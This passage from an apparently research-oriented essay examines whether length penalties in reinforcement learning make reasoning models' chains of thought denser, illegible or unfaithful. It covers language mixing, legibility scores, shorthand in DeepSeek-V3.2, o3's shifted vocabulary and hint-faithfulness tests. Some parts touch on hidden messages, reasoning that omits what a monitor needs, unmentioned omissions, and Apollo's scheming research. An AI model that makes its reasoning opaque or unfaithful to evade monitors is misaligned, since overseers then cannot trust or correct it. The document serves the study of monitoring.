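They also disagree about why mixing helps. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to switching into the model's stronger language, and think a model that reasoned in that language throughout would do just as well. Li and colleagues think that combining languages can itself help. To support this, they trained a small network to predict from QwQ-32B-Preview's internal activations whether a switch would help, and used it to block or force switches. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the examination problems, where two-thirds of the network's interventions encouraged English even though QwQ was stronger in Chinese.

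The gains were small and varied a lot between repetitions. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking tokens may itself lower accuracy, because it forces the model to continue with a word it would not otherwise have produced. Of the 2,670 natural and forced switches they tested on the examination problems, about 76% did not change whether the answer was correct, 14% made a wrong answer correct, and 10% made a correct answer wrong. The explanation based on stronger languages therefore accounts for more of the evidence, though it doesn't fully explain the MATH-500 result.

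Some language switches save tokens. The English word "undefined" is one token in QwQ-32B-Preview's tokenizer, while two possible Chinese equivalents take two each. But English made up only 4.28% of the model's tokens on Chinese questions. Even if each English phrase had replaced a Chinese one twice as long, mixing would have shortened the chains by only about 4%. With a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, this saving would be worth less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on a typical chain of 2,100 tokens.

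A model would have to switch languages often to save many tokens by mixing them, but Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, found no sign that frequent switching helps. Switching frequency had no significant relation to accuracy in about 7,000 chains of reasoning, and it correlated with wrong answers in a later, larger set. Using words with the right meaning correlated with correct answers, but switching fluently did not. These are correlations, and a model may switch more when it is already struggling. Li and colleagues observed QwQ-32B-Preview change language completely when it was stuck, and it often still didn't find the answer.

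### How legible the chains are

A reader who knows both English and Chinese, or has a translator, can follow most of the mixed text in these examples. Illegible reasoning is a more serious problem. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jozdien's study of 14 models, found that R1-Zero, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning, then returned to coherent text in their final answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was noticeably more legible.

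The study scored each model's chains of thought, with higher numbers for less legible text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, while smaller models trained on R1's output averaged about 3.3. R1's score is surprisingly close to R1-Zero's, given how much DeepSeek did to make R1 readable. Within a family of similarly trained models, larger ones tended to be less legible. Reasoning was also less legible on harder questions, so monitoring may be least reliable on the questions where reasoning matters most.

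To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jozdien cut off the reasoning once its legibility passed a threshold and made the model answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%. The missing part evidently helped, but the strange words may not have been the reason. Cutting a chain short also removes any later readable steps and leaves the model fewer forward passes for computation. Cutting legible chains at the same point would show how much of the fall comes from shortening alone.

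The study considers several explanations, including hidden messages, leftover habits that no longer do anything, and accidents of training. None of them requires the text to be denser than English. Random words that carry no information make a chain of thought longer, and R1-Zero had no incentive to remove them because its training didn't penalize length.

Other researchers dispute how common such text is. Some who regularly use DeepSeek's models say that R1 usually reasons in readable prose, far closer to ordinary English than the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which has a peculiar vocabulary. One read hundreds of reasoning chains from DeepSeek and other open models without finding the kind of nonsense the study describes. Critics also suggested that the companies hosting the models for the test might have run them incorrectly, but Jozdien replied with evidence that hosting did not fully explain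 the nonsense.

Defenders of the study also make the fair point that R1 is a poor test of what reinforcement learning does by default, because DeepSeek trained it on readable examples. But those examples seem to have made little difference to the scores. R1-Zero is the better test, and the evidence about it is mixed. DeepSeek and the legibility study both found its chains of thought hard to read, while Li and colleagues found little language mixing when they always chose the most probable token. Scoring R1-Zero's answers to the same questions with and without random sampling would show how much of the disagreement comes from the sampling.

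## Controlled experiments with length penalties: what models leave out

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a length penalty, but several research groups have taken models that already reason at length and trained them further with one.

### A penalty relative to other correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, started from two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems with the reward

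$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{length} - \mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct attempts at the same problem. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, which is below 1, sets the strength of the penalty.

Of the four attempts in the earlier example, the two correct ones have 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, so $\mu$ is 4,000 and $s$ is 2,000. The shorter attempt is one standard deviation below the mean, which gives $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, and the longer one is one above, which gives $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, their rewards are 0.89 and 0.71. Both wrong attempts get 0, whereas the simpler penalty in the earlier example also favoured short wrong answers over long ones. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence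 that training is more stable when the length penalty applies only to correct answers.

The penalty per token in this scheme depends on the problem. Near the mean length, it is about $\alpha/(4s)$, which is 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in the example. If the standard deviation $s$ were only 500 tokens, the penalty would be 0.2 per 1,000, well above the level at which ungrammatical English broke even for GPT-4o, or Chinese for R1, in the prompting experiments. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of the argument, because on some problems a denser style would have increased the reward if the model had tried it.

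GRPO usually divides by the spread of rewards, which defeats this design. As with DeepSeek's language reward, when every attempt at a problem is correct, a tiny penalty affects training as much as a large one. Arora and Zanette left out the division after finding that, with it, even $\alpha = 0.05$ sharply reduced accuracy along with length.

### Cutting off long attempts

The other common method is truncation, which sets a limit of $L$ tokens:

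$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a correct answer appears within the first } L \text{ tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the 2,000-token attempt earns 1 and the other three earn 0. An attempt of 3,900 tokens would earn as much as one of 100. R1-Zero's limit of 32,768 tokens worked the same way but was high enough that it didn't affect most attempts.

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2025) lowered the token limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000. *DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025), an NVIDIA study, examined why truncation often reduces accuracy. At the start of training, all 16 attempts at nearly half the problems earned no reward, so the model learned mainly from problems it could already solve briefly. GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, which often blocked updates to words such as "wait" and "alternatively"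 that begin new lines of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues loosened the limit on updates, skipped problems where all attempts succeeded or all failed, and scaled rewards across the whole batch instead of within each problem. Their 7-billion-parameter model then wrote over 70% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. The accuracy losses in other experiments may therefore come partly from the training method, and not only from the reasoning the models left out.

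### How far the reasoning shrinks

Reasoning shrinks most on easy problems. Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model used 65% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 37% fewer on MATH500 and 16% fewer on AIME 2024. Its accuracy fell by 1.7, 2.2 and 3.3 percentage points respectively. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a model of the same size could lose 90% of its reasoning on GSM8K and still answer correctly.

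Arora and Zanette also trained models with no length penalty ($\alpha = 0$), and some of these models' outputs still got shorter. The researchers traced this to training software that divided each attempt's contribution by its length. When they removed the division, length stayed the same. Without a control like this, researchers can mistake shortening that has another cause for an effect of the penalty.

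*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) penalized only the tokens above a target length. During training, it raised the penalty while the average length was over the target and lowered it otherwise. The table gives its results on four competition sets and those of Hou and colleagues on four mathematics sets. The last column, calculated from the others, is the penalty above which the shorter reasoning earns a higher reward.

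| Experiment | Model | Average tokens | Accuracy | Break-even penalty per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | R1-trained, 1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% | 0 |
| Hou and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% | 0.007 |
| Li and colleagues | R1-trained, 1.5B | 15,727 → 5,873 | 33.1% → 33.9% | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, 12,000 target | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 19,553 → 14,428 | 75.5% → 74.6% | 0.002 |
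| Li and colleagues, 8,000 target | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 19,553 → 12,042 | 75.5% → 70.1% | 0.007 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's results make the method look better than it is. DeepSeek had trained that model only on examples, so any reinforcement learning was likely to improve it and could hide accuracy lost by shortening its reasoning. QwQ and Qwen3-4B-Thinking had already gone through reinforcement learning, and both lost accuracy.

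Even so, these losses are small relative to the tokens saved. For R1, reasoning in Chinese or Korean became worthwhile only at a penalty of about 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, around seven times the highest figure here. For Qwen3-235B, the threshold for Chinese was lower, between 0.006 and 0.02. The comparison puts Chinese at a slight disadvantage, because nobody had trained those models to reason briefly in it.

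### Why accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Some of the text that models leave out under a length penalty had been lowering their accuracy. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (ICML 2026), Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota trained three small models with penalties of different kinds and strengths. In many cases accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when a penalty held it to about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without one. The same pattern appeared in programming, though it was weaker in Qwen3-1.7B, which did as well or slightly better with no penalty.

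To explain the peak, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one. Their "mode accuracy" is the share of problems where this answer is right, and their "mode leakage" is the average share of attempts that give a different answer.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems. With medium-length reasoning, it gets the first problem right nine times. It gets the second right three times and gives the same wrong answer five times. Its accuracy is 12 out of 20, and its most common answer is right only on the first problem. With longer reasoning, it gets the first right six times and the second five times, and its wrong answers are all different. Its most common answer is now right on both problems, but its accuracy drops to 11 out of 20.

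The trained models behaved similarly. As chains grew, the most common answer was right more often, but individual attempts differed from it more often. Long chains may therefore still be useful to someone who samples many and takes a vote. Reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately, so if a model's chains are past the peak, shortening them raises the reward even before the length penalty is applied, and the model can gain this benefit without using a denser language.

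### What disappears from the text

Published chains and word counts suggest that the models mostly stopped repeating and checking themselves. On MATH500, Arora and Zanette counted words that signal different kinds of reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter model's output. At $\alpha = 0.4$, signs of verification fell from 4.6 to 1.2 per problem, of backtracking from 19.1 to 6.4, and of exploring another approach from 6.3 to 2.1.

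Hou and colleagues counted reasoning phrases per 1,000 tokens, because a shorter text would contain fewer of them anyway. Expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "hold on", became much rarer, and phrases about double-checking became somewhat rarer. "Let me compute" and "therefore" became slightly more common. Li and colleagues also found fewer phrases of reconsideration, while planning and summarizing remained.

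In one example from Hou and colleagues, the problem is to find the fewest miles Suzanne can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. The original model used 453 tokens to understand the question and 991 to check a wrong answer, then reached a 2,000-token limit during its second attempt. After training, the model used 166 tokens for understanding and 324 for checking, and reached the right answer, 36. Its second attempt was longer than the original model's, at 548 tokens. The excerpts from both responses are in ordinary English.

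Because R1-Zero had mixed languages, Hou and colleagues also tested readability directly by measuring how well another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could predict the chains. The base-2 logarithm of the chains' perplexity gives bits per token, which allows a rough test of density. If the models had packed the same information into fewer tokens, bits per token should have risen as length fell.

| Model | Fewer tokens on MATH-500 | Rise in bits per token if density explained the saving | Measured change |
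|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained, 1.5B | 65% | 187% | −1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 39% | 64% | +5% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 98% | −7% |

In the earlier formula, $I$ fell and $d$ hardly changed. Dropping grammar throughout, switching languages often or using a private code should each have made the text much harder to predict. However, predictability isn't the same as meaning, and an average would miss a few odd words.

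None of these studies reports that a model changed language or invented a code. But only Hou and colleagues describe a test that would probably have detected such a code, and all the runs used fairly small models. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model trained with a length penalty, is a harder case.

Arora and Zanette say that stronger penalties made the text less wordy without changing its meaning. Their examples only partly support this. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page that discussed apples, fingers, Boolean algebra and Euclid. After training at $\alpha = 0.4$, it wrote three full sentences, but the answer was still padded, since one sentence only identifies the two numbers as 1 and 1.

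In their other example, the model works out how many more euros than pounds a traveller gets by changing half of $300 into each. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the chain of thought has the calculations in full sentences. At $\alpha = 0.4$, it has only a plan to find the dollar amounts, convert them and subtract. The model then does the arithmetic in the visible answer, as short labelled equations such as "Pounds: 150 / 1.64 ≈ 91.46", so someone who read only the chain of thought would miss it. The output is shorter partly because some grammar has gone, but mainly because the model calculates once instead of twice.

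### Side effects in Qwen3-4B

Two researchers later used Arora and Zanette's reward to look for side effects in Qwen3-4B. They trained a small set of added weights on 2,400 of the same mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and left out GRPO's division by the spread. Most comparisons were between 100 training steps at $\alpha = 0.4$ and 100 with no penalty. The most compressed model was trained for another 60 steps at $\alpha = 0.6$, and the shortest outputs were about 15% of the original length. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, though they checked it with only one attempt per problem.

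They also found a likely reason models cut checking first. Among correct attempts at the same problem, the longest used "wait" more often per token than the shortest. Rewarding the shortest correct attempt therefore discourages backtracking, so the model can shorten its reasoning without finding a new way of writing.

The penalized model took more shortcuts than the original. In one test, the researchers gave both models a 2,500-token text with a single spelling mistake, "independant", and asked how many mistakes it contained. The original model checked the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 runs, while the penalized model was right in 84. A difference this large could arise by chance, but that is unlikely. In half of its failures, the penalized model had judged whole paragraphs at once and reported no mistakes. When told to work step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

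In another test, models had to move a function out of a block of code and return the full revised code. The most compressed model often stopped copying where the function had been, leaving out the rest of the code, which needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part did need editing, the model included it and performance recovered completely. The model never mentioned the omission in its chain of thought, so a reader of the chain could not have predicted it.

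All three models tested gave flat refusals more often on 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. They gave fewer refusals with an explanation, so the overall refusal rate barely changed. Another language model judged answers to 100 real chat requests and found no clear change in false statements, confusion, rudeness or the amount of information given.

The results on faithfulness contradict those of Arora and Zanette. Both experiments gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Arora and Zanette counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained a word such as "Stanford" or "professor". By that measure, faithfulness fell from 0.62 before training to between 0.48 and 0.58 afterward, but larger penalties did not consistently lower it further.

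In the later experiment, a language model judged whether the chain said that the answer depended on the hint. Faithfulness by that measure rose with the penalty in Qwen3-4B, in an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model and even in Arora and Zanette's own trained models. The researchers also reproduced nearly all the original scores by searching for keywords and placing the hint where Arora and Zanette had, so the results seem to differ mainly because the two experiments counted different things as faithful. A chain that mentions the professor, promises to think independently and then adopts the professor's answer passes the keyword test, even though it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. The later measure is closer to faithfulness as defined here, though it relies on a model's judgement.

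Chain length may explain part of the rise in faithfulness, because the original model's faithfulness also varied with chain length. At the strongest penalty, this could account for at most about 41% of the rise, and the researchers could not explain the rest. Hints are also a narrow test, because a chain can show that the model used a hint but omit other information that a monitor needs.

### Dense reasoning by instruction

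Models can write much more densely than these trained models did if someone tells them how. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) asked models to use at most five words per step and showed them handwritten examples. In one problem, Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and has 12 left. The ordinary version below is a paraphrase.

| Style | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Jason started with 20 lollipops. After giving some away, he has 12. The number he gave Denny is the difference between these amounts, so we subtract: 20 − 12 = 8. Jason gave Denny 8 lollipops. |
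| Compressed | 20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8 |

Anyone who knows school algebra can read the compressed line. On GSM8K, this style cut GPT-4o's output from 205 tokens to 44 and lowered its accuracy from 95.4% to 91.1%. Without the handwritten examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 65.5%, compared with 90.4% for ordinary reasoning and 61.9% for answering immediately. Small models also lost more accuracy than large ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen little text in this style and would do better after training on it.

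*Dual-Density Inference for Efficient Language Model Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar system called Denser. It sorts each question by subject, prompts the model to reason in that subject's notation, such as algebra or pseudocode, and then has the model expand the result into a readable answer. With Qwen3-14B, Denser used up to 62% fewer tokens than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.6% to 88.2%.

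Cruder instructions made the model less accurate. Telling it to abbreviate words gave lower accuracy on all eight tests than telling it to be concise, and saved slightly fewer tokens (51% rather than 54%). The smaller saving fits the earlier point that an abbreviated word often takes as many tokens as the full one. Allowing only numbers and symbols saved 66% of tokens but lowered accuracy on harder mathematics from 41.2% to 36.8%.

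Zhao and colleagues also claim to have measured the density of different parts of ordinary reasoning, but their printed formula gives higher scores to more compressible text, which is less dense. The token counts and accuracies don't depend on that formula.

These prompts explain why length penalties have produced so little shorthand. With Chain of Draft, GPT-4o used 161 fewer tokens per problem but its accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points, so the method breaks even at a penalty of about 0.27 per 1,000 tokens. Dropping checks from chains of many thousands of tokens broke even at a penalty below 0.01. The tasks and models differ, but the gap is large, and a model can drop a check without learning an unfamiliar style.

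Leaving out steps should lose some of its advantage over shorthand once the redundant checks are gone. On AIME 2024, Hou and colleagues cut QwQ-32B's output from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply when they cut further. Beyond such a point, shorthand may reduce accuracy less than leaving out another step. The telegraphic phrases that Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote during its brevity phase could be an early example of this shift.

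## DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3: is the shorthand a form of compression?

DeepSeek trained a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with a length penalty, and its reasoning looks abbreviated. It drops verbs and spaces, shortens words and sometimes switches to Chinese. If this shorthand is compression, it should take fewer tokens than the same text written out.

### What DeepSeek rewarded

The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists three parts of the reward for reasoning and tool-use tasks: a rule-based check of the result, a length penalty, and the language-consistency reward described in *DeepSeek-R1*. It gives no formulas for the last two. DeepSeek used GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards, so normalization doesn't magnify a small penalty.

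DeepSeek's version of GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. In Arora and Zanette's experiments, that division shortened outputs even without a length penalty, so V3.2 may have been under more pressure to be brief than the penalty alone created.

DeepSeek wanted V3.2 to be cheaper and faster to run. It also trained a variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced length penalty. The table compares the two models on three sets of mathematics problems, a programming test (LiveCodeBench) and a set of advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond). The last column is calculated from the others.

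| Test | V3.2 tokens | V3.2 accuracy | Speciale tokens | Speciale accuracy | Break-even penalty per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 16,000 | 93.1% | 23,000 | 96.0% | 0.004 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 19,000 | 92.5% | 27,000 | 99.2% | 0.008 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 27,000 | 78.3% | 45,000 | 84.5% | 0.003 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16,000 | 83.3% | 27,000 | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7,000 | 82.4% | 16,000 | 85.7% | 0.004 |

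These thresholds are close to those for the small models that learned to leave out checks. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added material on mathematical proofs.

In tests with tools, DeepSeek found that V3.2 often checked its own work redundantly, sometimes until it overflowed its 128,000-token context. The small models cut such checks first, so if length pressure had produced V3.2's shorthand, it would be odd for so many redundant checks to remain. But V3.2's reinforcement learning did not include those tool environments, and the model may repeat itself less on the kinds of problem it trained on.

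### Reasoning that gets terser as it goes on

In 2026, 1a3orn gave V3.2 puzzles about the order of several events, each named after an animal. A condition might be that Dog comes before Fish but after Cat. Anyone can generate new puzzles of this kind, so the model can't have memorized the answers. But the puzzles require only a narrow range of reasoning, so V3.2 may write differently on other problems.

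Early in a chain, V3.2 wrote mostly complete sentences, with an occasional missing verb. Much later it wrote fragments without verbs or spaces. 1a3orn tracked this change with two crude measures. Forms of "to be" became rarer as the chain went on, whether the software picked the most probable token each time or sampled more randomly. A growing share of punctuation marks had no space after them, as in "1,2,3,4".

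A length penalty doesn't obviously explain this timing. If it counts every token equally, dropping "is" from the first sentence reduces the penalty as much as dropping it from the last. People's notes also get terser once they have set out the problem, and a language model tends to continue in whatever style the text already has. A penalty could still favour the same pattern if full sentences help the model interpret the problem at the start but matter less later.

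### Counting the tokens

To save space, V3.2 sometimes made a list of short names for the animals and used them from then on. 1a3orn ran the names through a tokenizer and found that none of the four abbreviations saved any tokens. "Dg" and "Fs" are two tokens each, while "Dog" and "Fish" are one. "Cat", "Ct", "Bird" and "Bd" are all one token each.

The abbreviations did not save tokens in a later passage either. When 1a3orn restored the full names and changed nothing else, the passage went from 92 tokens to 89, so the abbreviations had made it about 3% longer.

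A model that invents a language to avoid a length penalty should settle on strings that use fewer tokens. 1a3orn concludes that V3.2 is instead imitating the notes people write in a hurry, when they save effort by writing fewer letters.

The test covers only one part of the style, the shortened names. Dropping "is" saves a token, and so, often, does dropping the space before a number, because many tokenizers treat that space as a separate token. Dropping a space between words usually saves nothing, because most tokenizers attach the space to the word after it. V3.2's shorthand therefore mixes habits that save tokens with others that waste them. A fuller test would also restore the verbs and spaces, and would use many passages, since a difference of three tokens in one passage could easily be reversed in the next.

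Omitting whole words can save many tokens. In *Write Like It's 1866*, Smith (2026) told models to write like old telegrams. They used 40% to 49% fewer tokens, and models from four families could still recover the information when answering questions about the 50 passages. But unless the instruction asked for lowercase, the models wrote entirely in capitals, like real telegrams, which reduced the saving by 14 to 19 percentage points. This resembles V3.2's "Dg" in that the models copied a human convention for brevity, including a part that adds tokens. gpt-5-mini, whose reasoning can't be switched off, reasoned so much about how to compress that it used about twice as many tokens as it did for plain text.

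The human origin of the shorthand doesn't rule out the length penalty as a cause. The model's original training text includes notes in terse styles that reinforcement learning could strengthen. A penalty could make a whole style more common because leaving out verbs saves tokens, even if the style also includes useless abbreviations. At 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, three wasted tokens lower the reward by only 0.00006, which is far too little to stand out from the random differences between attempts. A commenter on 1a3orn's post similarly suggested that a model's shorthand may follow its predictions of how humans write shorthand, rather than being the most efficient available.

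The token counts are therefore good evidence against an invented code, but weaker evidence that the penalty had no effect on style. Comparing V3.2 with Speciale on the same puzzles would help check for such an effect, because Speciale should use less shorthand if the penalty encourages it. The passages compared should be equally far into their chains, since Speciale writes longer chains and V3.2 gets terser as a chain goes on.

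### Chinese with typing errors

V3.2 sometimes put a Chinese phrase, such as 至少 ("at least"), into an English chain. The phrase makes sense in context, but V3.2 probably didn't use it to save tokens. "At least" is two tokens, so the Chinese can save at most one, which would raise the reward by 0.00002 at a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens. If the language-consistency reward works as it did for R1, one foreign word in a chain of 10,000 words would lower the reward by 0.0001, five times as much.

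A few times, 1a3orn saw Chinese characters that made no sense but sounded the same as characters that would. In one example, which another forum user had noticed, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). Both end in a character pronounced *dào*. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound in Latin letters and choosing from the matching characters, so they can easily pick the wrong one. The model probably learned the error from text that someone typed.

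1a3orn thinks these slips suggest that the model is imitating bilingual people working quickly through a problem. That may be too specific, since the same errors occur in all kinds of Chinese chat messages and forum posts. They are still hard to reconcile with a new language built for efficiency, because using the wrong character doesn't make the text shorter.

After reading hundreds of chains from V3.2 and other open models, 1a3orn thinks nearly all the odd text comes from human shorthand. 1a3orn didn't measure this, but some of the main evidence against this view has since failed to replicate. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats part of Jozdien's study, in which R1 often wrote nonsense, and changes only the company hosting the model. R1's average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.28, and no chain scored above 5. The new host's version was also more accurate. On the questions where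 the original chains had been least legible, wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

This convinced Jozdien that bad hosting had contaminated the results. The nonsense in R1's chains was therefore mostly a technical fault. The repeat did not cover R1-Zero or QwQ. Jozdien still thinks a model may benefit somewhat from illegible text, even when it would do better with legible text.

### Notations, languages and dense English

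1a3orn also doubts the prediction because people who are stuck on a problem rarely invent a language to solve it. They usually make small additions to a language they already have, such as the notation of calculus. The constructed language Lojban is less ambiguous than English, yet it hasn't featured in any important scientific discovery. 1a3orn argues that if a new language were a good tool for solving problems, somebody should have benefited from one by now.

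English can also be written more densely. 1a3orn points to essays by George Orwell, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and Gwern, which convey far more per sentence than most human writing or a typical chain of thought. A more capable model could make its reasoning denser just by writing better. 1a3orn expects chains of thought to become denser in this way and thinks human languages may work surprisingly well for this.

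Several people replied that a new language can appear without anyone inventing it. Human languages split and change gradually even though speakers have to keep understanding one another, and a chain of thought has no listener who needs to understand it. They added that inventing a language is hard work for a person, whereas training constantly adjusts the model's internal representation of words as a side effect of whatever the model is learning. 1a3orn answered that human thought also changes what words mean to the thinker, and that drift that makes a language neither more nor less expressive is a separate prediction. The post had not argued against that prediction, though 1a3orn considers it unlikely.

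This reply rebuts the claim that models won't develop new languages, but it doesn't link those languages to pressure for shorter reasoning, because drift can happen without a length penalty and saves no tokens. Much of the dispute in the same discussion was about OpenAI's o3, whose odd vocabulary looks more like drift than like the shorthand people use in notes.

Another reply is that the shorthand is English but may still be hard for a reader to understand. One participant compared reasoning from models that had not yet had safety training to personal notes on a phone, written in a shorthand that had evolved until nobody else could read it. Such notes can omit everything the writer already knows. If a model's reasoning did the same, it could stop being useful as evidence of misconduct even if the model wasn't trying to hide anything. Whether it was shorthand or a private code would then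 depend on how much of the missing context a reader could recover.

V3.2's animal puzzles are far from that point, because the chain includes the list of abbreviations and the reader can see the puzzle. A long coding task would be a harder test, since a note such as "same fix as before" could refer to something thousands of lines earlier.

Research on models' ordinary replies gives this objection some support. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) found that leading models overuse several constructions known to slow readers down, including nouns turned into verbs, rare sequences of words, and clauses with "that" left out, such as "the file the script deleted". Omitting "that" saves a token but leaves the reader to work out the structure. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (The Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) quotes the researchers'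 explanation that in mathematics, code and reasoning "there is a pressure for information density rather than successful communication". The study compared the models' text with paraphrases, which shows that the constructions are unusually common but not that a length penalty caused them. It also examined text written for users, and there is even less reason for a chain of thought to be easy to read.

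### Word frequencies in Qwen3's reasoning

Another forum writer tested the compression hypothesis by measuring entropy rather than looking for abbreviations. If reinforcement learning makes a model squeeze more information into each token, its reasoning should have higher entropy per token than other text. The writer gave the same prompts to two variants of Qwen3-4B, one trained with reinforcement learning to reason and the other trained to follow instructions. The writer told the second to think before answering so that it would also produce a chain of thought. The reasoning model's chains had about 0.7 bits less entropy per token than the instruction-following model's.

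The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. Its reasoning had lower entropy than its final answers, text from its base model, and the prompted reasoning of an older Qwen model with nearly the same tokenizer.

The writer calculated entropy from how often each token appeared, ignoring the order. This gives only an upper limit on the information in a token, because context makes most tokens easier to predict. If $X$ is a token and $C$ is the text before it, then

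$$H(X) = H(X \mid C) + I(X;C)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the entropy calculated from frequencies alone, $H(X \mid C)$ is the entropy that remains once the context is known, and $I(X;C)$ is the difference between them, which is never negative. In a text that alternates between "yes" and "no", each word makes up half the total, so $H(X)$ is 1 bit. But the previous word determines the next one, so $H(X \mid C)$ is zero.

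Frequency entropy is only an upper limit on the information each token carries, so a lower frequency entropy doesn't guarantee less information per token. Suppose ordinary text has a frequency entropy of 9.7 bits per token, and 8.7 of those bits are predictable from context, which leaves 1 bit. Reasoning text might have a frequency entropy of 9 bits, with 7.8 predictable from context, which leaves 1.2. The reasoning text would then carry more information per token even though its frequency entropy is 0.7 bits lower.

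Entropy also depends on which kinds of filler a model drops. Text for users contains varied adjectives and turns of phrase that make it pleasant to read but add little to the reasoning. A model that stops writing them uses a smaller vocabulary, so the entropy of its text falls even if no useful content is lost. Dropping very common words usually has the opposite effect. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and the remaining tokens alone have an entropy of 9 bits, the whole text has about 8.84 bits, and removing every "the" raises it to 9. Shorthand that omits such words should therefore raise entropy a little. The fall in Qwen3 suggests that any such increase was smaller than the decrease from lost variety, or that the chains kept repeating the same few terms.

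The comparison also provides little evidence about length penalties, since the writer did not compare models trained with and without one. In addition, not every model in it learned to reason through its own reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its smaller models to learn from its largest ones. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) specifies that these were the original Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, which includes Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's reasoning style is therefore largely copied from larger models.

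The writer acknowledged that the evidence was weak and proposed a better test, tracking entropy across many checkpoints from a single training run. If the model first sheds decorative language and then starts compressing its reasoning, entropy should fall early in training and rise later, in a J-shaped curve. If it never compresses its reasoning, entropy should fall and stay low. The writer found no public series of checkpoints suited to this test and could not afford a training run with enough pressure on length. Training with and without a length penalty would also show whether the penalty caused any later rise.

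Such a test should measure how predictable each token is in context, as Hou and colleagues did. They found little change, but they compared models only before and after training, so they would have missed an early fall in predictability followed by an equal rise.

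## OpenAI's o3 and its successors: English words with shifted meanings

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, uses ordinary English words in its reasoning in ways that make no sense in English. This makes its reasoning harder to follow than DeepSeek-V3.2's shorthand, where a reader can usually fill in what is missing. On a chemistry question about a ring-shaped molecule, o3 wrote: "But vantage illusions parted. Ok overshadow. Let's compute. But illusions parted." On the same question, DeepSeek's R1 wrote fluent sentences about how chemists number carbon atoms.

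OpenAI shows users only summaries of o3's reasoning. Most of what outsiders know about the full text comes from a paper that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published with OpenAI in September 2025. Apollo was looking for scheming, in which a model pursues an aim of its own while appearing to cooperate, and it published many of the chains of thought it read. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* calls the dialect in o3's reasoning "Thinkish", a name that had caught on online.

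### How often the words appear

The Apollo and OpenAI researchers looked for unusual vocabulary by comparing how often each word appeared in o3's chains and in a 2017 collection of web text. The extreme outliers included "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "vantage" and "marinade". In o3's reasoning on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as on the web. At that ratio, a word that makes up one in ten million words of web text would make up six in every thousand words of reasoning.

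The comparison also flags technical terms, which are rare on the web but common in chemistry problems, so someone still has to read the text to tell which outliers are odd. Still, it shows that the odd words are common. 1a3orn had suspected that the published examples were perhaps one in a thousand, picked for their strangeness, but withdrew the suspicion after another forum user pointed to these figures.

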